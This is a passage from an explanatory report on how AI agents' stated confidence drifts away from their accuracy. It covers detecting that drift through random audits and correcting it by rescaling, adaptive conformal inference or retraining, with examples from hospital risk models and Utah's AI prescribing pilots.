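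The experiment used search only for general knowledge and code only for maths, so the subject may explain part of the difference. It also used only small models, with three to seven billion parameters. Running code helped, but an average confidence of 87% in wrong answers would still be well above a 75% threshold.

### Useful for ranking, but not as a percentage

Matsnev tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on simulated online shopping, household chores and copies of real websites. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and all five were overconfident. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the task and the prompt.

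GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step still separated successful shopping tasks from failed ones well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.90. A company could use these confidence scores to decide which orders to review first, as long as it didn't treat a score of 80% as an 80% chance of success. On the copies of real websites, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, so even ranking tasks by confidence was unreliable.

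A high AUROC doesn't always show that the confidence is informative. When Matsnev multiplied GPT-5.1's confidence across all the steps of a household task, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96. Using random numbers instead of the confidence gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed attempts took more steps, so the product mostly measured length. Lin and colleagues similarly found that four models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

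Confidence in each step is also different from confidence in the whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any mistake spoils the result. No step falls below a 75% threshold, but if the mistakes are independent, the whole job has only a 36% chance of success.

But mistakes often aren't independent, so multiplying the percentages can give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues use the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The real chance is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. A developer who cares about the whole job should therefore ask for confidence in the whole job.

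### Hard tasks and unclear requests

An agent's low confidence doesn't show who should answer its question. If the agent can't tell which of two pumps is better value, a procurement manager can help. If an engineer requests "a pump" without giving a size, only that engineer knows the answer, and the manager would be guessing.

Matsnev had agents report separately how confident they were in their next action and how unclear the request was. If an agent rated the request unclear enough, it had to ask for clarification. In tests where half the requests were deliberately vague, agents generally got better at choosing which requests to ask about, but the models still differed widely. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the vague shopping requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%.

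The extra question also slightly lowered average success across all the models and tasks, from 28.6% when agents reported only a single confidence figure to 27.0% with the new method. Matsnev found that some agents used so much of their reasoning to judge whether a request was clear that they gave little thought to the action itself.

### Newer models and what confidence can detect

*Blind Spots* (2026) tested newer models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

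GLM-5.2's gap is much smaller than the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found after the work was done, although the tasks and methods were different. It would still matter at an approval gate. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that is always 13 points too confident can act alone when its real chance of success is only 62%. The expected cost is then 1.52, about 50% more than that of a review.

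Low confidence may also be a better sign of a hard task than of a mistake in an easy one. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict whether it would succeed. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Reordering the seals was an easy, routine task that the agent got wrong because it misread a list.

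## How an agent's calibration drifts, and how to detect and correct it

Calibration drift is a change over time in how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that has been 20 points too confident since its first day has a constant error rather than drift, and a company that has measured the gap can set the escalation threshold to allow for it. If the company wants approval for any action with less than a 75% chance of being right, it can set the threshold at 95%. But if the gap later grows to 30 points, actions that the agent rates at 95% will have only a 65% chance of being right, and they will still go ahead without approval.

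One measurement can't show whether a gap is new. Kaddour et al. and Matsnev each tested their agents at one point in time, so the overconfidence they found may have been there from the start. To detect drift, a company needs a baseline from the agent's first weeks and later measurements made the same way. For each action, it should record the stated confidence, the eventual outcome, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools in use.

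### The precedent in hospital risk models

Hospitals have long used statistical models to predict patients' risks. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues (2017) of models that predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury in hospital. The researchers built several models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUROC of around 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the patients became older and more likely to have had cancer or diabetes.

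EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of predicted to actual deaths therefore rose from about 1.4 to about 2.7.

If better care halves every patient's risk, a model's predicted percentages become too high, but its ranking of patients doesn't change, so neither does its AUROC. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* therefore tracked both the AUROC of hospital models and the gap between predicted and observed events. An approval gate compares an agent's confidence percentage with a threshold, so a company that watched only AUROC could miss the drift that matters most.

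Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid-cancer model ranked an outside group of patients well (AUROC near 0.90), but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. A purchasing agent moved from one factory to another could be miscalibrated from its first day.

All these models came to overestimate risk. An agent that did the same would be underconfident, which would waste approvers' time but let fewer mistakes through. An agent can just as easily drift towards overconfidence. It also has more parts that can change than a hospital's risk formula, which stays the same until someone edits it.

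### What makes an agent's calibration drift

An agent's calibration can drift when its mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in every order, and gets 95% of routine orders and 70% of unusual ones right. If 80% of its orders are routine, it is right 90% of the time and so is calibrated overall. If a new factory opens and half the orders become unusual, it is right only 82.5% of the time. An agent that had stated 95% for routine orders and 70% for unusual ones would have stayed calibrated, so good discrimination gives some protection against this kind of drift.

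A new model version can suddenly change an agent's calibration, since models differ widely in how well they estimate their own accuracy, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found. Retraining a model can also make a once-useful confidence signal misleading. Hathidara examined the probabilities that the small model Qwen2.5-7B assigned to each word it wrote. Before training, these probabilities predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. After training, their AUROC was 0.40 on a set of text games and 0.43 on simulated shopping, both worse than guessing, because the model had come to assign its highest probabilities on steps that led to failure. A gate that relied on those probabilities would have held back the better actions.

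New tools and prompts can also change an agent's calibration. Xuan and colleagues found that a search engine made the small model they tested more confident in its wrong answers, and Matsnev's figures for GPT-5.1 varied with the wording of the prompt.

Agents may also take on longer tasks as people come to trust them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, an agent completes 82% of 20-step jobs but only 61% of 50-step jobs. Stated confidence of 80% would be about right for the short jobs and almost 20 points too high for the long ones. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that an average over all steps can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a task. For example, if confidence is 2 points too low in nine early readings and 18 points too high in one late reading, the average gap is zero. Lin and colleagues recommend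 measuring calibration separately at fixed checkpoints.

This evidence is weaker than the hospital record because the studies compared models, tools and tasks side by side, and none followed one agent through months of daily use. They show that changing the model, tools or task can shift calibration, but not how often or how quickly this happens in practice.

### Why approval records can miss drift

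A manager reviews only the actions that the gate holds, which are the ones the agent is least sure about. If the agent is 95% confident that a bad order is right, the order goes ahead without review. As an agent becomes overconfident, more of its mistakes therefore go unchecked.

Approval requests can stop because the agents have improved or because they have become overconfident, and the number of requests doesn't show which. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the purchasing agents take 100 actions an hour and ask for approval of the 20 hardest, half of which are wrong. One month the requests stop and the managers' queue is empty. The agents may have learned to get 90% of those 20 right, so that they now make nine mistakes an hour in total instead of 17. Or their confidence may have risen by 30 points without any improvement in accuracy, so that they still make 17 mistakes an hour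 and no manager sees any of them.

The verdicts themselves may be wrong, especially when approvers are tired. Suppose managers review 200 of the hard actions, 100 of which are mistakes, but refuse only 40. They approve the other 160, so the actions look 80% right when only 50% are. If the company used these verdicts to correct the agent's confidence, it would raise the agent's confidence in such actions to 80%, above the 75% threshold, and the agent would stop asking about them even though half are wrong.

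A rising approval rate can also be mistaken for an improvement in quality. Yu, Jia and colleagues found that the approval rate among code reviewers rose by 14 points. A company that took approvals as proof of quality would have counted that rise as a gain, even if the code had not improved.

Real outcomes, such as whether the warehouse kept the pumps or sent them back, make better labels. But they can take weeks to arrive, and a refused order never has one. If a manager refuses a good order, it will probably stay on record as a bad one.

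### Auditing actions that nobody approved

To find the mistakes that went ahead, someone has to check a random sample of the actions taken without approval. Suppose the agents' confidence in these actions averages 99%, so a sample of 200 should contain about two mistakes. The company decides to raise an alarm if it finds five or more. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{200}{k} e^k (1-e)^{200-k}$$

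Each term in the sum is the chance of finding exactly $k$ mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the alarm goes off by chance in about 5% of audits. If the rate has risen to 3%, the alarm goes off in about 72%.

| Actions audited | Alarm at | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Detects a rise to 2% | Detects a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 mistakes | 2% | 14% | 35% |
| 200 | 5 mistakes | 5% | 37% | 72% |
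| 400 | 8 mistakes | 5% | 55% | 91% |

At six minutes each, 200 checks take 20 hours, or just under seven hours a month for each of the three managers. The chance that two audits in a row both miss a rise to 3% is only 8%. But if the agents take 10,000 actions a month without approval, that rise adds 200 mistakes a month. Checking about ten actions every working day is better than checking 200 at the end of the month, because the alarm can go off as soon as the fifth mistake turns up.

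Five mistakes are a sign of drift only because the agents had reported 99% confidence. If their confidence in the sampled actions had averaged 97%, the company should have expected six. It might still want fewer mistakes, but the agents' confidence would be about right. An audit of calibration therefore compares the number of mistakes found with the number expected from the agents' reported confidence, which is the sum of $1-p$ over the sample, where $p$ is the confidence in each action.

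The result also depends heavily on the auditors. If they notice only half the mistakes, an error rate of 3% looks like 1.5%, and the chance of an alarm falls from 72% to 18%. Auditors should have time to look up the contract and the stock records, and hiding the agent's confidence from them would keep it from influencing their verdict.

A random sample may contain few or none of the most expensive orders. The company can check those more often, provided it counts them separately from the random sample. Otherwise, a change in how many expensive orders it checks could look like a change in the agent.

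### What a clean start proves: Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah moves from approval to audit in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments from a fixed set to adults who haven't visited a doctor. It doesn't handle severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

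Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100. The highest error rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-e)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad e \approx 3\%$$

So 100 clean prescriptions are good evidence that the error rate is below 3%, and 500 are good evidence that it is below 0.6%. If the reviewing physicians notice only half of all mistakes, the 0.6% limit doubles to 1.2%.

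A spotless record is unlikely. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At 96%, the first 100 prescriptions would produce about four disagreements, and the chance of none would be under 2%. Some disagreements won't be errors, because two doctors can reasonably choose different creams. Somebody has to decide in advance which disagreements count as errors, or the physicians could explain away real mistakes later.

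Even a perfect record applies only to the version of the system that produced it and to patients like the ones it treated. The first people to try an acne app may be younger, or have milder acne, than those who come later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expires after twelve months and requires all parties to sign any change to the company's plan. But a record can lose its value as soon as the company installs a new model.

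Utah's earlier pilot shows the problem more clearly. In it, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then review 5–10% each month. Doctronic also plans to train the AI further on clinical outcomes. But the review phases depend only on the number of patients, so retraining the system does not return it to the first phase. The state's AI office could add a rule requiring this by amending the plan in writing.

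*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug. That would be a much stronger test than 250 renewals across all the permitted drugs, which range from painkillers to antidepressants and blood thinners. If only five of the first 250 patients took a particular blood thinner, finding no errors in those five renewals would rule out only error rates above 45%.

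Reviewing a fixed percentage is also a weak way to detect drift. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 5% is 50 reviews, half the smallest sample in the table above. To reach 200 reviews a month, it would need to renew between 2,000 and 4,000 prescriptions. With a fixed number of reviews, the chance of detecting a change would not depend on how many prescriptions the system renews. The plan also requires the company to report each month how often physicians agreed with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals, which is useful because refusals often go unreviewed.

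Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot in April 2026. According to Hooper Lundy (2026), another law firm, the AI office declined because it found the system to be "operating safely at the standard of care", and pointed to the physicians' continuing oversight. That finding may have been right at the time, but it doesn't cover later versions of the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that companies may propose safety benchmarks but the office must approve them. A lenient benchmark can make an audit useless. With 200 checks, an alarm set at ten mistakes instead of five would detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% only 8% of the time.

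### Rescaling confidence with fresh labels

Once an audit has found drift, the cheapest correction is to leave the agent alone and convert its stated confidence into a more accurate figure. Platt scaling does this with a curve fitted to past actions whose outcomes are known. If $p$ is the stated confidence and $q$ the corrected one, then

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The number $a$ pulls extreme percentages towards the middle if it is below 1, and $b$ shifts all percentages up or down. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a stated confidence of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 80% becomes 67%. If the agent needs a corrected confidence of at least 75% to act alone, it would have to state at least 90%.

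Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether two pieces of text had the same meaning. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.452 to 0.013. This corrected an existing error rather than drift, because neither the task nor the model changed between fitting the scaling curve and testing it.

The result also shows that a well-calibrated model can still give poor verdicts. On the general-language sentence pairs that Ahir used to test calibration, the model's verdicts had a correlation of about 0.1 at most with the right answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. One version wrongly reported a difference in 343 of 700 pairs. Rescaling made the model's confidence reflect this but didn't improve its verdicts. As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps all actions in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a manager find mistakes that the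 agent ranks among its most confident actions.

To correct drift, the company has to refit the curve as new labels arrive. The audit provides some, but 200 actions with two mistakes are far too few to estimate both $a$ and $b$ well. Adding carefully reviewed requests would help if the company weights the two groups by how common they are in the agents' work. The company could also keep the old $a$ and re-estimate only $b$, which needs less data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* chose Platt scaling over more flexible methods because its sepsis and delirium data sets were small.

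### Adjusting after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès designed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that keep changing. Suppose an agent assigns invoices to budget categories. The software keeps every category that the agent considers plausible enough. If only one remains, the agent files the invoice, and if several remain, it asks a person. The company accepts that the right category will be missing from the list 10% of the time. After each outcome, the software adjusts how strict it is:

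$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha^* - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate the software currently uses to draw up the list, and $\gamma$ is the size of the adjustment. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the right category was missing from the list and 0 otherwise.

Suppose both rates start at 0.10 and $\gamma$ is 0.02. If the right category is missing from the list, the new rate is 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082. The software then keeps more categories on its lists, so the agent asks more often. If the right category is on the list, the rate rises only to 0.102. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, which is why the method settles at one miss in ten.

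This correction has the best evidence under drift of those described here. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility and US election results, where the data visibly shifted, and proved that the average miss rate approaches the target however the data change. Neither test involved a language-model agent. The guarantee also takes many outcomes to become useful. With the numbers above, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within $4600/T$ percentage points of the target after $T$ outcomes, which is 23 points after 200 outcomes and 4.6 points after 1,000.

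The method also needs the right answer each time, which an approval gate doesn't provide. If the software learned only from invoices that a person had reviewed, most of its examples would have long lists, which usually contain the right category. It would then become less strict and send people fewer invoices. It should therefore learn only from randomly audited invoices. At 200 a month, collecting 1,000 would take five months. Even then, the 10% is an average over all invoices, and the ones filed without review could have a higher error rate.

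### Training an agent on final outcomes

A developer can also retrain the agent to state better confidence in the first place. Hathidara had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each of a set of simulated household tasks several times and state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. Each step then earned a reward based on how the whole attempt turned out:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This makes accuracy the best policy. If the real chance of success is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.70.

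Across four versions of the training, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that failure was common. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had a calibration error close to zero, even though it couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

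The agent also learned something more useful. On the first three steps of each task, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The test tasks were new to the agent but came from the same simulated household, so this too corrected a standing error. The part of the gain that comes from knowing the usual failure rate will probably disappear when that rate changes. If the agent moved to tasks it completes 60% of the time, it might keep predicting failure and send nearly all of them to a person. Retraining also creates a new model version, which needs its own check before anyone relies on it.

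### Judging the whole course of a task

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents a method that uses the record of everything the agent did, rather than what the agent states. The method computes 48 measurements from the word probabilities recorded during a task, such as how sharply they change from one step to the next, how unstable they are within a step, and how they look in the first and last steps. A simple statistical model combines these into one estimate of whether the task succeeded. The table shows the expected calibration error on three sets of questions.

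| Questions | Agent's stated confidence | Last step's word probabilities, rescaled | Whole course of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |

On the first two sets, rescaling the last step alone achieves most of the improvement. The large gain is on the hardest questions, but even there the AUROC is only 0.64, so the method is still poor at identifying wrong answers. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts only 90–95% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.031 is less precise than it looks.

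Zhang and colleagues report that the method also improved calibration on subjects it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on several sets of questions had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared on GAIA, a set of tasks it hadn't seen. This tests how the method handles a changed task mix, but not how it handles changes over months or a new model version. Refitting should also need fairly little data, because the method worked better than neural networks with between 100 and 400 recorded tasks.

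The method is hard to use with a purchasing agent for two practical reasons. Matsnev points out that most commercial models don't provide the word probabilities it needs. It also judges a task only once the task is finished, so it could hold an order the agent has prepared but not a payment the agent made halfway through. The same measurements might work on unfinished tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying this as a next step.

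### Returning to full approval after a model change

When a company installs a new model, the labels it has already collected describe the previous agent. The safest response is to treat the new version as a new agent and require approval for everything it does until the company has collected new labels.

The company can start by running the new version on a few hundred old orders with known outcomes, without placing any of them. This requires no approvals and would reveal an obvious problem, such as a model that reports 95% confidence on every order. The model may perform differently on this month's orders, so the next step is to run it on live orders, with a manager's approval required for each one. If managers find no mistakes in 300 live orders, the error rate is probably below 1%.

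Full approval can overwhelm the managers, because the agents take 100 actions an hour and the three managers can review only 30. But the company could give the new version 20 actions an hour and leave the other 80 with the old one. The 300 reviews would then take 15 working hours, about two days, provided the old version's approval requests go to someone else or wait. The company can then fit a new confidence curve, set a new threshold and return to random audits.

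This works only if managers review requests carefully. If they caught mistakes only as often as the testers in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands, 300 clean approvals would rule out only error rates above about 7%. During this period, it makes sense to give managers fewer requests and more time for each, and to plant some errors to check that they are reading.

If every small edit to a prompt required full approval, managers would soon stop taking it seriously. For minor changes, rerunning old orders and doing a larger audit the following week should usually be enough. A new model, a tool that can spend money, or a move to much longer tasks justifies full approval.

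Sometimes the supplier updates the model without telling the company. Where the supplier allows it, the company should keep the model on a fixed version in its settings. It can also monitor the agents' stated confidence, which doesn't require labels. If the share of actions rated above 90% jumps from 60% to 80% overnight, the agents may have become better or merely more confident, and managers should require their approval for every action until they know which.
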